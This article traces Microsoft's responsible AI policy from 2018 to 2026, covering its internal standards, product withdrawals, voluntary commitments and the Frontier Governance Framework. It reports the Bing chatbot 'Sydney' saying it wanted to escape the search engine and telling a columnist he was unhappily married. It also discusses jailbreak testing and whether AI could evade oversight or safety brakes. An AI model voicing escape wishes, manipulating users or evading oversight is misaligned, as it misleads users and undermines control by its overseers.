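# Microsoft's responsible AI policy under Natasha Crampton, 2018 to 2026

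## From six principles to internal rules, 2018 to 2022

Microsoft's responsible AI policy is the set of principles, internal rules and public promises the company uses to decide what AI to build, how to test it and who may buy it. It began in January 2018 with six broad principles. Microsoft added rules for its own product teams in 2019 and 2022, promises to governments and other companies in 2023 and 2024, and a policy on severe risks from the most capable AI models in February 2025. In 2026 it revised the severe-risk policy and described a redesigned set of product rules. Microsoft sells AI inside its own products and as services on Azure, its cloud platform. Other firms build the Azure services into software that Microsoft does not control, and several of the decisions below depend on that fact.

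Natasha Crampton, a lawyer who has worked at Microsoft since about 2011, oversees Microsoft's responsible AI policy. She has been the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer since 2019, according to the ChIPs speaker biography *Natasha Crampton*. Before that, she was lead counsel to the Aether Committee, an internal group of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff that advises Microsoft on AI ethics. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher, founded the committee in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. In 2019 the committee helped create the Office of Responsible AI, led by Crampton, which writes and oversees the company's internal AI rules. The committee handed its reviews of risky projects to the new office and continued to advise on newer problems.

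### The six principles and the first Standard

The six principles come from *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft's book on AI and society. In the post that launched it, Smith and Harry Shum, who then ran Microsoft's AI research, listed them as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. A list this brief gives engineers little to work with, as one of the book's own examples shows. A lending system might accurately predict that certain applicants have a 70 percent chance of default. If loan officers read that score as "bad credit risk" and refuse all of these applicants, they turn away the nearly one in three who would have repaid. The outcome is unfair even though the prediction is correct, and the team can't work out what to change from the word "fairness" alone.

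In their foreword, Smith and Shum expected the technology to mature first, then society to agree on principles, then companies to develop good practices, and finally governments to write rules. They thought this would take more than a couple of years but less than two decades. They called the idea that ethics could replace legislation "unrealistic and even misguided".

Crampton made the case for going beyond principles in a January 2021 Microsoft post titled *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*. By then, companies and institutions had published many sets of AI principles, which largely agreed with one another. She argued that this agreement changes nothing until someone puts it into practice. Her best evidence came from her own office's first attempt, the initial version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's rulebook for AI products. Microsoft issued it internally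 in the fall of 2019 and tried it out with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked the examples of what could go wrong, but they struggled with how open-ended the rest was and asked for concrete requirements and criteria.

Crampton did not think rules could cover everything. For hard cases, Microsoft relied on its Sensitive Uses process, which requires teams to report certain projects to the Office of Responsible AI for individual review. An Aether working group had proposed the criteria in 2017. Microsoft completed more than two hundred of these reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, with an increase after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Crampton's main example of a refusal was a 2018 decision not to supply a California police department with real-time facial recognition for body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft made that decision before the first Standard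 existed, so it is evidence for case-by-case review but little evidence of how the rules worked. Crampton gave the number of reviews but not the number of refusals, which makes it hard to judge how strict the process was.

### How the second Standard works

A working group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, according to Microsoft's reference guide to it. Microsoft published the 27-page *Responsible AI Standard, v2* in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022).

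Microsoft said it wrote the Standard because of a "policy gap", in which laws and norms had not caught up with the risks of AI and product teams needed instructions in the meantime. Crampton gave the same rationale in the Microsoft post that accompanied the release, *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, writing that the law was "lagging behind" and that the company had a responsibility to act. She gave a second reason in an interview with Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, whose article Jordan News reprinted as *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Pointing to the European Union's proposed AI rules, she called this "a critical norm-setting period" and said she hoped the Standard would contribute to the debate about what society should demand of technology companies. So Microsoft wrote the document for legislators as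 well as engineers. Its rationale sits a little awkwardly with 2018, when the company's leaders advised governments to let principles and practices settle first; four years later, the company gave the absence of law as its reason for writing its own rules. The two positions are compatible, but acting first also lets a company offer its own rules as the model.

The Standard divides the six principles into 17 goals, and each goal into numbered requirements, which are steps a team must take. Many requirements come with recommended tools. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness only refer teams to older company policies, so most of the new material concerns accountability, transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety. For many goals, a team must choose how to measure success, set thresholds called Responsible Release Criteria, run the evaluation and record the results. Microsoft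 set no numerical thresholds in the published text, leaving each team to set its own.

Goal A1, the first under accountability, requires an Impact Assessment, a document that records a system's purpose, the people it affects, and its likely benefits and harms. A team must complete it early, typically while still defining the product, and must secure all required approvals before development starts. The team must review it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. In the template, which Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Standard, the team lists the stakeholder groups for each intended use and what each group could gain or lose. It rates how mature the technology is, how complex the task is, and how much control people keep over the result, from only responding to system alerts to approving every action. It must also describe how the system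 could fail and how someone could misuse it.

Goal A2 deals with the uses most likely to do serious damage. A Restricted Use is one that a law or an internal policy already limits, and the team must follow whatever requirements apply. A Sensitive Use is one that meets any of three triggers in the template:

- it could affect a person's legal status or rights, or access to things such as credit, education, employment, healthcare or housing;
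- it could cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- it could restrict or undermine a person's human rights.

Misuse can also make a system a Sensitive Use, even if the team has good intentions. The team must report a Sensitive Use to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the review.

Goal A3 requires a system to be "fit for purpose", meaning that it offers a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. For each model, the team must document how well the inputs and output represent their intended concepts. This is a more demanding test than accuracy, because a system can reproduce its training labels perfectly and still fail if the labels do not measure what the product's name implies.

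Goal A5 concerns human oversight. The team names the people who will run and supervise the system after release. These people must be able to understand its intended uses, interpret its behavior, and know when and how to override it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The team then has to test whether they can do their jobs in realistic conditions, using a near-release version of the system.

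### The speech-recognition study

The fairness goals owe a good deal to an outside study that embarrassed the whole industry. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers, from North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers from two places in California. From these they took short clips and matched the two sets on the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip, which left 2,141 clips per group and 19.8 hours of audio. They compared each machine transcript with a human one and computed the word error rate:

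WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the machine substituted, left out and wrongly inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript.

Across the five systems, the average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the best of the five, at 0.27 and 0.15. These averages understate the practical difference. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered useless, made up 23 percent of those for clips from Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those for clips from white speakers.

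Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems' word lists covered 98 to 99 percent of what both groups said. Grammar did not seem to explain it either, since the Black speakers' words were, on average, slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict. But when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap was just as large, which points to the acoustic model, the part of the system that processes sound. The two groups came from different regions, which weakens the comparison. But the Rochester speakers, who used few features of African American Vernacular English, had error rates close to those in California, so dialect probably accounts for much of the difference.

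Crampton drew a similar lesson. She acknowledged that although Microsoft had collected diverse speech data, its testing before release had not captured how much speech varies. The company hired a sociolinguist, who showed it that people also speak differently in formal and informal settings. Crampton told Hill that treating race as the factor that determines how someone speaks was "a bit misleading". She also concluded that teams should bring in such experts early, and that collecting data from a community raises questions about how to do so respectfully.

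Goal F1, on quality of service, turns this experience into a procedure. A team identifies the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, and checks whether its data covers them. It then sets a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum difference between groups. Microsoft's 2020 speech system had a gap of 12 percentage points, which F1 would have required its team to measure before release and work to reduce. The team would also have chosen its own maximum. If a gap remained, it could have documented "justifiable factors", such as background noise, and disclosed the gap to customers. Crampton's 2022 post describes what Microsoft changed in its process but gives no new error rates for the improved system, so it doesn't show how far the gap closed.

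### Emotions, faces and voices

The fit-for-purpose goal had its most visible effect on Azure Face, a service that let customers' software analyze images of faces. Among other things, it labeled a person's expression as anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness or surprise. Under the A3 test, the input is a picture of a face, the output is one of these eight labels, and the concept the output should represent is what the person feels. The service is valid only if facial expressions reliably indicate feelings and mean roughly the same thing across places and people.

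Crampton objected to these assumptions. Experts inside and outside Microsoft had told the company that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that inferences from faces do not carry over well between uses, regions and demographic groups. They also raised privacy concerns. She did not cite a failed accuracy score, and a better score would not have settled the disagreement over what emotions are. Microsoft's research arm had already published *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (2021) nearly a year earlier.

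On 21 June 2022 Sarah Bird, a manager at Azure AI, gave the details in a Microsoft post, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft withdrew the features that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed them to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Another reason for the withdrawal, Bird wrote, was that open access to such predictions invites stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. The gender feature also recognized only two categories, which Crampton told Hill was "not consistent with our values".

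Any customer could still detect where a face is in an image, which way it points, and whether it is blurred or wearing glasses. Microsoft also kept the withdrawn features for its own controlled accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind and low-vision people. That exception is sensible for age or hair, which a blind user may well want described. It fits less well with the argument about emotions, because the science is just as unsettled when the user is blind. But in Seeing AI, Microsoft controls how the features are used. It therefore withdrew them from customers on two grounds, their doubtful validity and its lack of control over how customers used them, and seems to have treated the second as decisive.

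Microsoft also placed new limits on customers of two products that worked as intended. Custom Neural Voice, another Azure service, creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real speaker's. Companies used it for advertising characters, but fraudsters could use it to impersonate people. After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft restricted who could buy it, defined acceptable uses in advance, and required speakers to confirm that they had authorized the use of their voice. The recordings also carry watermarks that Microsoft can detect. Existing customers needed approval by 30 June 2023 or would lose access, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*.

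Microsoft then applied the same approach to facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. New customers had to apply and explain their purpose, and existing ones had a year to win approval. Only customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team were eligible, according to InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*. A moratorium dating from 2020 still excluded police departments in the United States. Crampton told Hill that Microsoft had considered selling to police in states that had since regulated the technology, but decided against it for the time being.

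### How binding the rules were

In January 2018, Shum told Axios, in *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, that ideally the company would not ship an AI system until it had passed its tests, but that "we're not there yet." The 2022 Standard set "Responsible Release Criteria" but still did not make release depend on meeting them. Its requirements for human oversight (A5.7) and for making a system intelligible to decision-makers (T1.6) handle missed criteria in nearly the same way. The team must consult the reviewers named in its Impact Assessment, and for a Sensitive Use the Office of Responsible AI as well. Together they draw up a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it, and neither requirement stops the release in the meantime.

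Other goals have different consequences for falling short:

| Requirement | Shortfall | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| A3.7 | Evidence does not support an intended use | Drop the use from customer materials and tell customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system; then correct the documentation |
| A5.7 and T1.6 | The system misses its release criteria | Agree a plan with reviewers for managing the gap |
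| RS1.8 | The system cannot meet its reliability criteria | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
| RS3.4 | A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements misses its criteria | The Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed |

The firmest checkpoint in the text is at the start of a project, where A1 requires approval before development begins. After that, the strongest power is the discretion of Crampton's office over Sensitive Uses. A reasonable defense of this design is that teams set their own thresholds, and an automatic stop would tempt them to set low ones. Still, the outcome depends on how willing reviewers are to say no to colleagues with a product to ship, and an outsider cannot check that from the document.

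In June 2022, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman told Sharon Goldman of the technology site VentureBeat that the Standard was a big step forward because it moved from ethical concerns to management practices and documentation. He also listed what it lacked, including audit trails, independent oversight, public reporting of incidents, and openness about how Microsoft reviews its own projects. In the same article, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute praised the document for being specific but criticized it for giving too little weight to the environmental impact of large models.

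The Azure Face decision drew more suspicion. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay wondered whether it was "an easy win", since the product did not work and was hurting the company's reputation. He pointed out that the withdrawal covered only Azure Face, while Microsoft had patents and research projects on reading emotion in meetings and video calls. He wanted a company-wide halt. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suggested to Hill that such features may not have been worth much money, and predicted that companies would be slower to give up profitable intrusions such as targeted advertising. Microsoft could not say how many customers had used the features, so outsiders could not test that suggestion.

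The closest Microsoft came to a reply was a sentence already in Crampton's post, which said the company would "carefully analyze" every system that claims to infer emotions, whether or not it uses faces. McStay had read that sentence and thought it much weaker than a promise to stop. Microsoft invited critics in general to send comments and described the Standard as a "living document". It did not offer the independent oversight that Shneiderman had asked for. Under the 2022 text, a team with an unresolved problem takes it to the company's own Office of Responsible AI.

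## Generative AI and voluntary commitments, 2023 and 2024

The 2022 Standard worked best when a Microsoft team could state its product's purpose and test the product against it. Large language models generate text in response to almost any request, so they have no short list of uses. The most capable ones also came from another company, OpenAI, the San Francisco firm behind ChatGPT. It trained its GPT models on a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft ran the finished models on Azure, put them into its own products and sold customers access to them. Crampton's office therefore had to apply its rules to products whose most important component came from OpenAI.

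### GPT-4 and the new Bing

Microsoft began exploratory tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, months before the model's public release, according to a case study in its policy blueprint *Governing AI* (May 2023). The first step was red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Working with OpenAI, the testers used the model without added safeguards and tried to get harmful answers from it, to learn what it could do and how people might misuse it. Other experts then attacked the planned search product over many rounds.

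Red teaming can show that a harm is possible but not how often it will happen. To measure frequency, Microsoft built partly automated tests for harmful content, claims that the source material did not support, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft ran these tests on each change before putting it into the product. It also added filters that flagged harmful text in questions and answers, and a "metaprompt", or standing instructions for how the model should behave. The chatbot received the top search results as material for its answers and linked to its sources.

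Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within weeks, the New York Times published a conversation between the chatbot and Kevin Roose, one of its technology columnists, on its front page. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was unhappily married. In the blueprint, Microsoft described the problem more mildly, writing that very long chats could produce answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". Microsoft capped the number of exchanges in a session until it could find a better fix.

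Microsoft learned about the long-chat problem during the preview, so months of testing had either missed it or underestimated it. The company argued that some faults only appear in use. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. This defense has some merit, since no test team can imitate millions of conversations, and a small preview limits the damage. It is weaker if Microsoft already knew about the fault. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

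Users also did not know exactly which model they were testing. Microsoft confirmed only in March, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, that Bing had been running on an early version of it for the previous five weeks, GeekWire reported.

### The joint safety board and the India test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the British government in October 2023, dates the board's processes to 2021 and describes how they worked. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams then documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them. Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product afterwards. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Frontier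 models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

That account left out an episode from 2022. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees had accused the company of recklessness (Roose, 2024). One of them, former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

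Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said further research had shown that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

Microsoft has admitted that the central claim is true. It is less clear how much of the strange behavior the early GPT-4 caused. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", so some complaints may have concerned older software. According to Madhyamam's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive,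 Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam's article places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker investigation, but Roose had already reported it in 2024.

The board existed to review a model before people used it, but it approved this one afterwards. That matters more than the size of the trial. Microsoft's initial denial also suggests that the company had no ready record of which models it had given to which users.

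### Staffing and the end of the Ethics & Society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, the press reported that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of its Ethics & Society team. Crampton explained the decision on 1 May in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). The year before, she wrote, the company had invested in the team responsible for Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, and had moved some Ethics & Society staff into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. She called this a hard decision and said that a single team could not have done the job for the whole company.

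Crampton set out three priorities: committed leadership, a governance system spread across the company, and investment in people. She reports to Smith, who chaired a Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Senior leaders in each main business group were responsible for the work, and a network of responsible AI "champions" supported them. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

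For the other 220 or so, it was a core part of a wider job. Crampton said the total had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figures. She argued for spreading the work because people inside a product team can influence a design while it is still easy to change. She repeated the argument in Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, where she rejected an "after-thought bolt on checklist" just before a product ships. But people inside a product team also answer to managers with deadlines, which can make it harder to object. Microsoft partly conceded this point later in May, when it promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team every high-risk system.

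By May 2023 Microsoft had completed roughly 600 Sensitive Uses reviews, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. The company wrote that the pace had quickened, but its totals imply only a small rise, from about 12.5 reviews a month over the preceding three years to about 13.5.

### The proposal to license powerful models

Microsoft published its blueprint on 25 May 2023, with a foreword by Smith. In 2018 he had expected governments to write rules only after companies had developed good practices. Now he wanted legislation, and the company made five proposals:

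- build on government safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids;
- give different legal duties to the companies that make applications, models and data centers;
- make AI more transparent and give academics and nonprofits more access to it;
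- form public-private partnerships to deal with the effects of AI on society.

The third proposal included the licensing plan. For applications, Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough. Laws against discrimination in lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses AI. For the small number of "highly capable" models, it wanted a new agency to issue licenses, an idea Altman had put to Congress the week before. The agency would first need to decide which models to cover. Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, and moving soon to a test based on what a model can do. Computing power is a poor long-term guide because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it.

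A developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it before release. The agency could check progress at several points, and the developer would monitor the model after release. Data centers that tested or ran such models would need licenses too, covering cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Their operators would have to know who their customers were in sensitive cases, much as banks do, and might report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run.

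Microsoft's main reason was that these models' abilities are hard to predict. Some had appeared only as the models grew, and the company had sometimes discovered a model's limits only through controlled releases to users. It also argued that society should not depend on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone", since other developers might be careless or malicious. The plan included data centers because they are large, expensive and necessary, which makes them an effective place to enforce the rules.

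An obvious objection is that licenses favor companies that can afford them. Microsoft would have needed a license at nearly every level, but it had the money and lawyers to get them. The company anticipated part of this objection, writing that licensed infrastructure need not belong to a large cloud provider and that developers could build their own. That would help a utility or a well-funded laboratory but do little for a small laboratory. Still, Microsoft's self-interest does not refute its argument about unpredictable models, and its recent Bing launch was a good example of the problem.

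The case for safety brakes was weaker. Microsoft raised the possibility that a very capable AI might work around them, and answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside testing group, had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. That finding was reassuring about the models of 2023, but the brakes were meant for later ones. Microsoft acknowledged this in the same passage by calling for more research and industry-wide testing.

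In its October 2023 document for the British government, Microsoft still supported licensing. Smith was still calling for common rules three years later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI. The commitments were to apply until regulation on the same subjects came into force. They covered only models more powerful than any then released. The text listed GPT-4, the model behind Bing's troubles, among the existing models, so it was not covered.

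Crampton reported on progress in Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments*, published in October 2023 ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. The right-hand column below comes from the longer, more detailed document for the British government. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who steals them can run the model.

| White House commitment | What Microsoft reported in October 2023 |
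|---|---|
| Have internal and external experts red-team models | An internal AI red team dating from 2018; arrangements for outside testers still in progress |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Work with other developers on how to disclose dangerous capabilities |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Encryption, with stricter controls for highly capable models |
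| Reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities | A new AI bug bounty of up to $15,000, starting with Bing |
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | Automatic disclosure in Bing Image Creator |
| Report on capabilities, limits and safety | Notes for customers; first annual transparency report still to come |
| Research risks to society | Grants program supporting 125 new projects, partly on aligning AI with human goals |
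| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | Research on AI for science, and grants for beneficial uses |

Several of these measures predated the commitments. Since July, Microsoft had added the bug bounty and linked the Responsible AI Standard more closely to its security rules. It was still planning the outside testing and the annual report.

Microsoft also promised more than the shared text required. Between May and July it committed to implementing NIST's framework, publishing the annual report, and arranging outside red teaming before releasing any new, highly capable model it trained itself. It also said it would support a national registry of high-risk AI systems. In its own commitments document, Microsoft (2023) promised with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI to work with the government on a forum that would recommend safety standards clear enough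 for third parties to check. The companies would update the White House at the end of the year.

Later in July, the same four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By October 2023 the forum had published case studies on red teaming, to which Microsoft contributed, and had begun work on a process for developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it published technical reports, including guidance on how companies could implement their safety frameworks. The forum's output in this period was mostly advice its members wrote for one another, which can spread good methods quickly but gives outsiders no way to check whether a member follows them.

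### How well Microsoft kept its promises

The White House did not set up a system to monitor the commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the fullest outside assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company scored a point if information it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the whole group resolved their disagreements.

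Microsoft scored 73.3 percent (22 of 30 points), placing fourth behind OpenAI (83.3), Anthropic (80.0) and Google (76.7). The average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top score of two points out of three.

Wang and colleagues named the few companies that met the hardest indicators, which makes it possible to identify five of Microsoft's eight missing points:

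- testing for every category of risk in the commitment;
- sharing non-public information with the government;
- running a program to detect insider threats to model weights;
- giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority;
- helping citizens understand the technology, which no company achieved.

The fourth of these is striking given Crampton's figure of nearly 350 people, but headcount did not earn the point. Google and Inflection earned it by building safety assessments into their pre-launch process and authorizing their teams to block malicious users. The insider-threat result may be harsh, because Microsoft's October 2023 document mentioned monitoring for insider threats to its cloud, though it did not describe a program specific to model weights.

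The score measures what a company disclosed, which is only a rough guide to what it did. A company could keep a promise privately and get no credit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. The method can also be too generous. It excluded press reports, so the India test could not count against Microsoft. It also gave some credit for belonging to groups. Seven companies earned a point for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's six members took the top six places, but they were also the biggest developers, with the most staff to document their work. The study therefore shows that Microsoft documented its work better than most signatories, but not how much the commitments changed its behavior.

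### From the United Nations to Seoul

From October 2023 Crampton also served, in a personal capacity, on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the group recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and an exchange for technical standards. To help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, it proposed a training network, a global fund and a common framework for data. It also proposed a small AI office within the UN to coordinate the work. The group did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, so its plan was much less strict than the national licensing regime Microsoft had proposed.

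Crampton's membership did not commit Microsoft to any of this. That same month, she and Smith published *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* for the company, under their job titles and on Microsoft's website. They looked at how other technologies were governed for ideas that could apply to AI.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Microsoft and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organized. Of Microsoft's voluntary commitments, these had the most direct effect on its own rules. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would test for those risks and what it would do as a model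 approached the thresholds. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul text required a company to stop at certain thresholds, which each company set for itself. Microsoft's 2022 Standard had no such requirement, since a team that missed its release criteria could agree on a plan with its reviewers and continue. Microsoft published its own thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025.

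## The Frontier Governance Framework of 2025 and its 2026 revision

The Frontier Governance Framework, which met the Seoul deadline, is narrower than the Responsible AI Standard. It covers only Microsoft's most capable models, and only abilities that could threaten national security or endanger the public on a large scale. Microsoft screens a model for early signs of these abilities, tests it more closely if any appear, rates the danger, and must lower a high rating before release.

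### Screening a model

In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the company lists three tracked high-risk capabilities:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use one;
- offensive cyberoperations: giving significant help to someone planning highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
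- advanced autonomy: completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research.

Microsoft builds many small models designed for speed and did not want to run specialist weapons tests on all of them. It therefore begins with a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to measure six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous capabilities. These are general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 percent on it, which leaves room to detect improvement.

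Under the 2025 text, a model needs this screening if a Microsoft team is optimizing it for frontier capabilities, or if the company otherwise expects it to have them. It also needs screening if its pre-training, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of data, takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The criterion based on Microsoft's judgment can cover a capable model trained with less computation.

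Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, after pre-training, and before release. It repeats it at least every six months because new tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) can make a model more capable.

A model goes on to closer testing if it shows "frontier capabilities". In 2025 Microsoft defined these as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. This definition leaves out a model that only matches the strongest existing models, even if those models are already dangerous.

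### From rating to release

The closer test is the deeper capability assessment. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, a practice called elicitation. They may fine-tune it on the dangerous task, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, and they should allow for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft then considers factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the finished product. It also considers how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. The result is a rating for each capability:

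| Rating | Weapons | Cyberoperations | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the planning | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person to correct complex errors |
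| High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or a person with some scientific training meaningful help with a known one | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts devise new attacks on hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

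Microsoft may release a model under its ordinary responsible AI rules if the model is rated low or medium. If a model is rated high on any capability, the company must protect the model's weights against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and has testers try to steal them. For models rated critical, Microsoft promised its strongest security but admitted that suitable methods still needed work. These methods would probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

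The company also adds safety measures, which can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring customers for abuse, or releasing the model to a few trusted users first. It then tests the model again, and every rating must now be low or medium. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better methods exist, a promise the 2022 Standard did not contain. The company repeated the promise two months later in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure under a voluntary reporting scheme.

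The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the risk ratings from before and after the safety work, along with a recommendation. The recommendation must include arguments that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

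### A worked example

Suppose Microsoft trains a model that can finish a variety of office and programming projects that would each take a person several days, and can recover from serious errors on its own. In the screening, it scores far above existing models on planning, tool use and software engineering. Those scores are enough to require a deeper assessment, in which testers give the model better tools and harder projects.

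This model rates high on the autonomy table. A medium rating covers only a few hours of work and assumes that a person steps in when something complicated goes wrong. A critical rating would require the model to run the whole process of AI research, not just finish separate projects. Because the model rates high, Microsoft must secure its weights, add safety measures, test it again and show the executives that the rating has fallen to medium or low.

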